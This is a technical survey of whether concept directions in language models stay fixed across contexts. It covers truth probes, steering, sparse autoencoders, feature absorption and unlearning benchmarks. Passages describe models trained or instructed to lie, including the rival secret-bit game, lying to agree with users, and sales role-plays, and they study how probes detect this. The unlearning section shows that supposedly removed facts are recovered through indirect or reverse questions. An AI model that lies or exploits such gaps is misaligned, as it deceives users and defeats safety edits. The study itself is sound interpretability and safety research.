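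The third explanation is that the probe never measured factuality. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but reverse it for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu applied such a probe to a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival. With rivals, the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the bit, which appears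 in the prompt. Even so, the first probe's low score did not mean that the information was gone.

This explains the first opposite-day result well, but it explains the later flips less easily because the improved training set included cases where the factual and expected answers differ. Still, a probe can classify those cases correctly while tracking something other than factuality. On opposite day, the speaker presumably still accepts the true answer and says the reverse, whereas the character in the chakras conversation sincerely asserts false claims. A direction for what the speaker accepts as true would therefore stay the same on opposite day but flip in the chakras conversation. Distinguishing it from a direction for factuality would require training examples in which the speaker is sincerely wrong.

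### Rotation across layers

Directions can also diverge within a single pass through the model. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at every layer. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, but from about the ninth layer they moved apart, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite.

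The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion or say whether an object was to the left or right of someone else. In role-plays where lying served a goal, such as closing a sale, the directions diverged without any instruction to lie. The pattern did not appear when the model answered wrongly because it lacked knowledge. In those cases, true and false statements were harder to separate and formed curves instead of two clear clusters.

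The apparent rotation does not require any concept to change direction. Suppose that a layer represents whether the statement is true along a fixed direction T, with strength t, and which answer the model will give along a perpendicular direction A, with strength s. Yang and colleagues kept only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so a true statement led to "True" under honesty and "False" under lying. The two differences in means are then

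honest: tT + sA

lying: tT − sA

cosine = (t² − s²) / (t² + s²)

If early layers represent only truth, s is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when s equals t and to −0.8 when s is three times t. A shift in emphasis from the statement's truth to the planned answer would therefore look like rotation, although T and A stay fixed. Jayabahu's game could be used to check this by training one probe on both conditions and testing whether it still detects truth in the last layers.

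Yang and colleagues also copied the outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying from a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in behaviour, and the rotation grew with it. Copying from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The team concludes that the lying and the rotation share a cause, not that one produces the other.

Whatever causes the change in angle, it affects deletion and steering differently. Suppose a concept's difference in means has cosine c with the deleted direction v in a new context. As with overlapping senses, ablation then removes a fraction c² of its squared length, while steering by α moves activations only αc along the new direction:

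| Cosine with the original direction | Removed by ablation | Effective steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | α |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5α |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| −1 | 100% | −α |

If a concept's direction reverses in a new context, steering has the opposite of its intended effect, but ablation still removes the concept as thoroughly as before. If the direction rotates by 90 degrees, neither method works on the concept, and ablation still removes whatever else lies along v in the new context. Reversal can also make affine editing fail, because the fixed value b that marked the harmless side may now mark the harmful one.

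Choosing a different layer can solve one problem and create another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements in layers 4 to 10 got negated statements almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, honest and lying directions diverged in the later layers. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth direction fitted on plain text worked in chat format at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.92, but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

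### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Even within one kind of prompt, the same vector can have opposite effects on different inputs. Braun measured this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or personality trait. Each steering vector was the difference in means between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't, computed from 250 pairs. Steering worked on average, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

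Two geometric properties of the training data predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. If two pairs have differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the steering vector is their mean, (1, 0), and the average cosine is 0.98. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same mean but an average cosine of only 0.32, so the steering vector alone isn't enough to determine how much the examples disagreed.

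The other predictor is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, partly because Braun recorded activations at the answer for some formats and just before it for others. No format was consistently best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. The individual questions that went wrong varied much more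 between formats. Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple to represent some behaviours.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down what happens at a single input. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. For a small step along v, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

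Jv lists how much the step raises or lowers the model's score for each token, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is small if the step has little effect on later layers. The second, responsiveness, equals √[P(1 − P)] when the concept's tokens have total probability P, so it is small when the concept hardly fits the context. The third, alignment, is negative if the step raises the scores of other tokens more, on average, than those of the concept's tokens.

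Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied considerably between contexts.

The same reasoning applies to deletion, although Shafran and Geva tested only additions. Ablation is a step of −(h·v) along v, so its first-order effect on the concept's probability is −(h·v)(v·g), where g is the direction in activation space that raises this probability fastest. The formula matches the one for a later weighted sum in the "kill" example, except that g changes with the context. Deleting a large component along v can therefore have little effect on a harmless sentence if later layers don't use it there, while deleting a small component can matter a great deal in another sentence. The approximation becomes less reliable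 as the deleted component grows.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

The effect of steering can vary between inputs even if every concept keeps a fixed direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea. It accepts that concepts are directions but drops the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular, because superposition rules that out.

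The representations of an input and a fluent output that expresses the target concept differ by a sum of contributions from many concepts. The direction of this difference is the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many inputs will usually deviate from the axis for any particular input. Gao and colleagues describe this deviation within a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept, and the other summarizes the remaining concepts. Deviating into some sectors of the plane helps bring out the target concept, while deviating into others delays or suppresses it.

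According to the hypothesis, the size of the deviation's effect is predictable from the axis and the steering vector, but the favourable sector is not. For example, suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could then come from equal amounts of the first two or from the third alone. Because the concepts differ, the same deviation may help in one case and hinder in the other.

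Gao and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis made the concept appear only at higher strengths, but it also kept the text coherent for longer. In individual inputs, the favourable sectors moved little as the strength increased. Inputs with similar difference vectors did not respond to steering at similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

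Some of the geometry follows from the definitions. Any vector splits into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular contributions must cancel because their total lies on the axis. A noisy measure of steering strength would also produce the near-zero correlation. The stable sectors are better evidence because the definitions don't guarantee them.

The hypothesis is compatible with Braun's predictors, which concern how well a behaviour can be steered on average rather than how a single input responds. It also implies that a cleaner average vector will not make every input respond alike, which is one reason to choose the intervention separately for each input.

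### How context moves individual words

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied single words, so their evidence is more relevant to word senses. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept:") and in five others that emphasized, for example, the feelings or typical situations associated with the word. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the other five.

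Each word moved in its own direction. The leading direction of variation explained only 7% to 15% of the differences between these movements, and abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. Hu and colleagues therefore describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure.

Their other measurements suggest that the movements still had much in common. The typical angle between a word's movement and the average movement was about 38° to 50°, compared with about 90° for unrelated directions. Much of this similarity may come from the sentence's wording, which was the same for every word. The sentences also brought out different aspects of a word's meaning without selecting one of its senses, so the experiment does not show whether the direction for a sense stays fixed.

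### Evidence for stable directions

Directions often generalize. For example, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) chooses between candidate answers using a difference in means from only fifty labelled examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a change of register leaves the truth direction for medical questions largely intact, although negation and a change of dataset cause real failures.

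Some apparent changes in a direction come from refitting it in each context. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instructions for the secret-bit game. A single probe trained on one reference prompt had AUROCs with rivals between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Probes trained separately for each variant ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made the direction look heavily dependent on the prompt. Refitting does not explain the flips in Gemma, where Lampinen and colleagues kept the direction fixed, but it is a reason for caution about studies that fit a new direction in every context. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a conversation and found that directions from neighbouring turns were the most similar. It then used all turns together to obtain one direction for the whole conversation.

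Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both general and specific truth directions exist. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional truth, worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance, with AUROCs around 0.55, when the model lied to agree with a user or when the user had asked for false statements. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Poor transfer between contexts therefore does not rule out a common direction.

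Ordinary cosines can also exaggerate how much two directions differ. Ying and colleagues used a version that takes into account the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √[(aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb)]

The correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same activations explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A strong relationship is unsurprising, since this measure compares the probes' outputs directly. It is still useful, because two weight vectors can differ greatly in directions where the activations hardly vary and yet give nearly the same scores.

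A direction that detects a concept in every context may still be a poor target for an intervention. Ying and colleagues found that steering their model along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. They also projected out four general directions and then trained new probes, each on one kind of truth. Each probe remained accurate on its own kind but fell towards chance on the others. If word senses behave similarly, deleting a direction that represents violence across all texts could still leave probes able to detect the violent sense of "kill" within each kind of text.

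## Do sparse autoencoders give each sense its own direction?

To find most of the directions discussed so far, researchers had to choose a concept and collect texts with and without it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled activations. If one of them represented only the violent sense of "kill", a researcher could delete that direction without harming the word's other senses.

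### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation x in two steps. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of which should be zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to approximate x:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The columns of D are the directions d₁, d₂, …, usually of length one, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimizes

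|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Arora and colleagues applied similar sparse coding to static word vectors, but a sparse autoencoder can give the same word different features in different sentences.

The "kill" example shows why a dictionary might contain one direction per sense. An SAE could rebuild the activations (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) from three features, one for the word form and one for each sense part. Each activation would then need strengths of 3 and 2, for a penalty of 5λ. If the SAE instead gave each whole activation its own direction, each would need a single strength of √13, for a lower penalty of about 3.6λ. But that solution needs a separate feature for every sense of every word, whereas features for "violence" or "software" can help to rebuild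 many words. A dictionary of limited size may therefore represent a sense as a combination of reusable features.

Deleting a feature usually means setting its strength to zero:

h' = h − fᵢdᵢ

Setting a feature's strength to zero differs from directional ablation. In the second solution, the feature for the harmful use has the direction (3, 0, 2)/√13, and projecting out that direction removed 48% of the benign activation. But the encoder can calculate the feature's strength as 1.8 times the third coordinate, which is zero for the benign use, so setting the strength to zero leaves (3, 2, 0) unchanged. Turning off a feature may therefore leave the benign sense intact even if the feature's direction overlaps with it, provided that the feature is inactive whenever the word has that sense.

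### PS-Eval and the word "space"

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, introduced a benchmark called PS-Eval to test whether SAEs separate senses. It contains 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), in which both sentences share a target word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, and in the other half it has different meanings. PS-Eval compares the most active feature at the target word in the two sentences:

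| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive | false positive |
| Different top feature | false negative | true negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning.

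One different-meaning pair is "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". To see what the top features represented, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied each one's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final activation into word scores. The highest-scoring words for the astronaut sentence's top feature included "flight", "plane", "shuttle" and "gravity". Those for the other sentence's top feature included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", although "shuttle" was also in the top seven. A same-meaning pair matches the gap between the teeth with an open space in a jungle, and these two sentences should share a top feature.

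Their other examples are less convincing. For "ball" meaning a dance, the feature mostly favoured word fragments such as "oons" and "istics". For "save", they interpret "Cache" as a sign of saving data, but the sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer.

### How well the senses separate

The published SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues tested often had the same top feature for different meanings:

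| SAE trained on | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5, so the Pythia and Gemma SAEs hardly separated the meanings. The GPT-2 SAE did almost as well as the best SAE the team trained.

Larger dictionaries helped up to a point. These are the accuracies for SAEs trained on two layers of GPT-2:

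| Features in dictionary | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.601 | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Layer 6 | 0.498 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

Minegishi and colleagues also replaced the encoder's ReLU with each of two newer activation functions that give better reconstructions for a given number of active features. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. They ranked the three by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In layer 4, ReLU scored 0.762, the best JumpReLU 0.667 and the best TopK 0.655.

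ReLU clearly leads, but JumpReLU comes second on F1 and TopK comes second on accuracy. An SAE with the same top feature for every pair would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The best JumpReLU SAE was very close to this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, which implies an accuracy of 0.5. The best TopK SAE had a recall of 0.620 and a precision of 0.694, which implies an accuracy of 0.67. In layer 6, the best TopK SAE also had a higher F1 than the best JumpReLU SAE (0.632 against 0.620).

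These SAEs were also not very sparse. On average, 531 features were active at once with ReLU and more than 700 with JumpReLU, in a model whose activations have only 768 entries. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give 20 to 200 active features as the usual range. The ranking may not hold for SAEs in that range.

Specificity rose in deeper layers, starting at about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve. Within layer 4, it was much higher for SAEs trained on the attention output than for those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings. This fits what attention does, but specificity alone is weak evidence for their conclusion because, as they point out, an SAE that picked its top feature at random would have a specificity of almost 1. The attention SAE had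 a lower F1 than the other two, and reconstruction error grew with depth, so noisier features could explain part of both results. Scott and colleagues also did not find that deeper layers were always better.

Two further problems affect the whole benchmark. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may represent something other than the word's meaning. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) argues that WiC does not specify how finely to divide meanings, so language models often draw finer distinctions than its labels do. An SAE with separate features for a clearing and a gap between teeth would lose points for a reasonable distinction.

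### Features that respond to every sense

Ait Hou and Hwa, whose neuron experiments separated the effects of word and meaning, also examined SAEs. They looked at all the features that were regularly active for a word, not only the strongest. A feature counted as active if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the word's two senses. It counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and, as with neurons, its averages for them differed by less than half a standard deviation. The table gives the sense-blind share of active features in two published SAEs for GPT-2:

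| Layer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 features | 31.7% | 29.1% | 24.1% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| 128,000 features | 32.6% | 31.3% | 25.7% | 22.4% | 25.9% |

In SAEs for Pythia-410M, between 19% and 36% of a word's active features were sense-blind. Quadrupling the dictionary for GPT-2 made the share slightly larger in four of the five layers. A word had about 34 active features in the first layer, 10 of them sense-blind, and about 19 in layer 8, 3 of them sense-blind.

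The true shares of sense-blind features may be higher, because with about ten sentences per sense, sampling noise alone would push more than a quarter of features with no real preference over the threshold of half a standard deviation. But a sense-blind feature, like a sense-blind neuron, may represent the word itself.

Feature 5132 in layer 8 of the smaller GPT-2 dictionary is the most striking example. It fired about equally for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature that responds the same way to 232 words cannot identify any one of them. It also fires on 47.5% of all inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that some features that fire this often track a token's position or part of speech. Feature 5132 could be one of these, in which case it is weak evidence of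 how SAEs represent ambiguous words. Deleting it would still affect both senses of all 232 words.

### How far the two studies conflict

Minegishi and colleagues present larger dictionaries as an improvement, while Ait Hou and Hwa found no benefit from a dictionary four times the size. The two studies largely agree where they tested similar sizes, but their ranges overlap only in part. Most of the gain in PS-Eval came from increasing the dictionary to about 25,000 features. A further fourfold increase, to 98,000, did not change accuracy in layer 4 and raised it by 0.03 in layer 6.

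The measures are also compatible. Suppose that "bank" activates a strong "finance" feature in one sentence, a strong "river" feature in another and a weaker "bank" feature in both. Under PS-Eval, this would be a complete success because the top features differ. Under Ait Hou and Hwa's measure, one of the two active features in each sentence would be sense-blind. But even PS-Eval's results for GPT-2 don't show cleanly separated senses, since the same feature came top in 62% of the different-meaning pairs.

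The two studies can't be compared exactly because their data differ. Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs, by default on WiC text, which gave higher precision but lower recall than training on general web text. Ait Hou and Hwa used published SAEs and chose words whose two senses were far apart in meaning, which should have made the senses easier to separate. Both studies measured only which features were active, and neither deleted a feature and tested each sense afterwards.

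### Senses as combinations of features

A newer experiment supports the idea that a word's sense is spread over several features. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the score that a model's activation gives to a word into contributions from individual features. In Qwen3.5-2B, insect features contributed more to the score for "bug" in a sentence about insects, and software features contributed more in one about software. The paper then selected eight features for each sense of a word and assigned new sentences to the sense whose features contributed most. This identified the right sense 89.9%, 92.3% and 79.8% of the time in three models. However, removing one sense of "bug" might require deleting all eight of its features, and features about insects or software are also active for many other words.

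In Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in these tests, some features clearly cover two senses. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) found that an ordinary SAE used one feature for "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers. Deleting that feature to remove either sense would harm the other. Another feature covered "flash" as a sudden event and, much more rarely, as the name of Adobe's software.

Levinson then added a second, smaller SAE, trained to rebuild each of the first one's directions from a few shared components, and penalized the first SAE for every direction that was easy to rebuild. The penalty for a direction with squared rebuilding error e is exp(−e/σ²), which is close to 1 when the rebuilding succeeds and close to 0 when it fails. With this penalty, the two kinds of cookie got separate features, and Adobe Flash got its own. In GPT-2 large, the method separated "too" meaning "excessively"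 from "too" meaning "also". Replacing the model's original activations with the SAE's output increased the prediction loss by 3.1% with the penalty, compared with 2.5% without it.

Levinson selected these examples, and the SAEs for Gemma had not finished training. The examples show that a merged feature can result from how researchers train the SAE, so it does not necessarily mean that the model itself fails to distinguish the senses.

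### Suppressing the features of broader concepts

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) did suppress features, though for broader concepts: parts of speech, news topics, emotions and types of entity. They first measured how differently each neuron or feature responds to the concepts in a set, using a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between its activation distributions. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.343 for the model's own neurons and 0.600 for an SAE with 65,000 features. For news topics, the averages were 0.366 and 0.709.

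Larger and sparser dictionaries scored higher. The scoring method may explain part of this, because a feature that fires for only one concept scores 1, and a feature that rarely fires is less likely to fire for a second.

Next, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to stop the model from recognizing one concept while it still recognized the others. One method set all of the target concept's strongest features to zero. Another, which they call APP, multiplied each feature's strength by one minus the estimated probability that a strength of that size came from the target concept. A feature shared by several concepts then loses less when its strength is typical of the others. These are the drops in accuracy with the same SAE:

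| Concepts | Method | Drop for target | Average drop for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Set to zero | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Parts of speech | APP | 0.581 | 0.278 |
| News topics | Set to zero | 0.674 | 0.071 |
| News topics | APP | 0.624 | 0.022 |

Zeroing the features for one part of speech destroyed the model's ability to recognize the others just as thoroughly. When the features for one news topic were zeroed, the model still chose the right label for most other topics, but with very little confidence. The probability it gave its answers fell by 0.434 for the target topic and 0.428 for the rest. Accuracy alone would not have shown this damage. With APP, confidence on the other topics did not fall.

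Across all tests on Gemma, APP was more selective with SAE features than with ordinary neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while zeroing was more selective with SAE features in only 19 of 40. SAEs therefore helped mainly when the edit took account of how strongly each feature was active. However, in the second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, APP increased perplexity by between 1.3 and 7.1 when applied to SAE features, but by less than 0.3 when applied to ordinary neurons.

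The edits acted only in the last layer, at the token where the model gives its answer. Features for different answers may overlap more there than features for the concepts do earlier in the text. The experiment thus shows how suppression affects the model's choice among labels, but suppression may affect the senses of a word differently.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature, which may become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect such splits by training a classifier on the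 best feature, then the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, it probably holds part of the same concept.

Feature splitting can give the senses of a word separate features, but it can also divide one sense among several features, so deleting one of them may remove only part of that sense. In Levinson's improved SAE for Gemma, two features covered web cookies, one of them more specific to tracking and privacy. Deleting either would leave the other active.

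The opposite happens when a dictionary is too small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes "hedging", in which an SAE with fewer features than the model merges correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. Deleting a merged feature removes all the features combined in it.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fired on most words starting with "s", but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. The specific feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along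 the probe's direction.

They confirmed that the model used this contribution. Deleting the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" when it was asked for the word's first letter. After they projected the probe's direction out of the feature, deleting what remained had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and q is the direction for everything else about "short". If each has its own feature, rebuilding the activation p + q requires both features to have a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (p + q)/√2 rebuilds it just as well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE therefore reduces the penalty by switching off the general "starts with S" feature whenever the specific "short" feature is on. Chanin and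 colleagues reproduced this in a toy SAE with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

Absorption mainly makes the removal of a sense incomplete. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for violence and a specific one for the violent sense of "kill", which has absorbed the general one. The general feature then does not activate on "kill a person", so deleting it changes nothing there. Its top examples would not reveal this gap, because they would all be violent. Deleting the specific feature instead removes violence from "kill" but not from "stab".

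The harm to other uses depends on how the researcher deletes the feature. Setting the feature to zero affects only the contexts in which it fires. Projecting its direction out of every activation also removes part of whatever the feature has absorbed, even in contexts where it doesn't fire. In the calculation above, the feature's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so the projection would remove half of p's squared length from every word starting with "s". With the measured cosine of 0.12, the projection would remove only about 1.4%.

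Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. In a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues also report that absorption increases with dictionary size in every design except Matryoshka SAEs. These nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first features must reconstruct the activation without the rest. In the other designs, a larger dictionary also made it harder to remove an unwanted association, such as that between gender and profession, from a classifier.

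ReLU SAEs had the most absorption in that update, although they had done best on PS-Eval. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a feature that absorbs the general properties of one sense becomes stronger and more specific to it, which could make the top features for two senses more likely to differ. So even when an SAE scores well on PS-Eval, deleting the top feature may not remove the sense.

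*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that absorption accounts for only 19% of the words that first-letter features miss overall, although the share reaches 50% to 71% in some sparse SAEs. Absorption also tends to involve many specific features, each taking over about 1% of the missed words. Other misses occur because the model represents the first letter only weakly, so there may be no second feature to find and delete.

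## What benign use is lost when harmful use is removed?

Researchers can also remove knowledge by retraining a model, without choosing a direction or feature to delete. This method, called unlearning, trains the model to lose the knowledge in one set of texts (the forget set) and keep what it knows about another (the retain set). Several unlearning studies test harmless uses of a word or concept after removing a harmful one, which experiments on deleted directions rarely do. Most of these studies concern whole topics or dual use, and only a few of their test questions involve different senses of a word.

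### Pushing activations towards a random direction

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a widely used method that acts on activations. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give the quantity that its training minimizes. In simplified notation, it is

L = a × (average of |h − cu|² on forget texts) + b × (average of |h − h₀|² on retain texts)

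Here h is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation in the original model at the same token. The vector u is a random direction of length one, c sets the length of the target vector cu, and a and b are weights. The first term moves every activation on a forget text towards cu, which is meaningless, so later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps activations on retain texts close to h₀.

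Unlike directional ablation, RMU replaces the whole activation with a vector unrelated to the concept. It also changes the model's weights, so the effect can depend on context. A model could learn to push the activation at "person" in "kill a person" towards that vector and leave the activation at "Python" in "kill a Python process" alone. If RMU damages a benign use, training failed to separate that use from the harmful one, even though RMU can treat them differently. The damage doesn't prove that the two uses share a direction.

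Training can't separate the two requests at "kill", however, because their activations there are identical. Suppose that such an activation, originally h₀, accounts for a share p of the forget tokens and a share q of the retain tokens. If training could set it freely, L would be smallest at

h = (ap·cu + bq·h₀) / (ap + bq)

In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) weighted the retain term 1,200 times as heavily as the forget term. At that weighting, an activation equally common in both sets moves less than a thousandth of the way towards cu. One 100 times as common in the forget set moves about 8% of the way, and one that never occurs in the retain set moves all the way. A real network can't set each activation independently, but the calculation suggests that a harmless use of a word is at most risk when the retain set doesn't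 contain the word.

RMU may also hide knowledge without erasing it. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing particular directions, or steering along them, restored unlearned knowledge.

### Other uses of the name "Challenger"

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, introduced a benchmark called SUITE that tests what happens to words from a forgotten topic. One of its four topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. The forget set covers 25 facts about the disaster. The retain questions include several kinds that an imprecise method might damage:

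- other uses of words from the topic, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor, or the maker of a car called the Challenger
- questions with the same form, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres
- other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight
- general knowledge

The questions about other uses are close to a test of word senses, because "Challenger" is the name of a shuttle, a car and a place, as well as an ordinary noun.

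Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a subset of SUITE that follows the design of an older dataset, LKF. Every forget question in this subset names the disaster, and the retain questions are about other space missions, so the word "Challenger" appears only in the forget set. The table compares RMU with two other methods. GradDiff makes the answers to forget questions less likely and the answers to retain questions more likely. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, trains the model to refuse forget questions and to keep its original output probabilities on retain questions.

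| Accuracy on | Original | GradDiff | RMU | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other uses of topic words | 70% | 42% | 56% | 70% |
| Questions of the same form | 36% | 6% | 34% | 36% |
| The shuttle itself | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 64% | 84% | 87% |

RMU damaged benign use in a way that the general-knowledge score barely reflected. When Peleg and colleagues asked ten harmless questions containing the capitalized word "Challenger", the model produced gibberish for all ten. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word, it repeated "Answer" over and over. With "challenger" in lower case, it gave plausible answers to the same questions, though many were wrong. The model had evidently learned to react to a particular spelling. The drop from 70% to 56% is seven questions out of 50, so the "Challenger" questions alone could account for it.

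RMU also failed to remove most of the knowledge. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no wording of the question brings it out. Direct questions about the disaster revealed 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions, which leave out the name and refer to "the disaster of January 1986", raised this to 80%. Reverse questions, which state the fact and ask for the event, revealed 100%. The training therefore blocked knowledge of the car and the ocean floor along with most direct questions about the disaster, but people could still get facts about the disaster by avoiding its name.

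JensUn++ preserved the other uses of the topic's words and left only 4% of the facts recoverable, but the model lost everything it had known about the shuttle itself. When asked when Challenger first flew, it replied that it could not verify the information. The method preserved other uses of the name better than harmless facts about the same object. This fits the calculation for overlapping senses, in which removal damages related senses more than unrelated ones, although these facts differ in subject matter rather than in word sense.

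GradDiff's low score on questions of the same form shows that removal can damage answers even when the questions share no topic words with the removed material. A question about Usain Bolt is unrelated to the shuttle, but the phrase "how many seconds after" was enough to disrupt the answer.

### Adding harmless uses to the training questions

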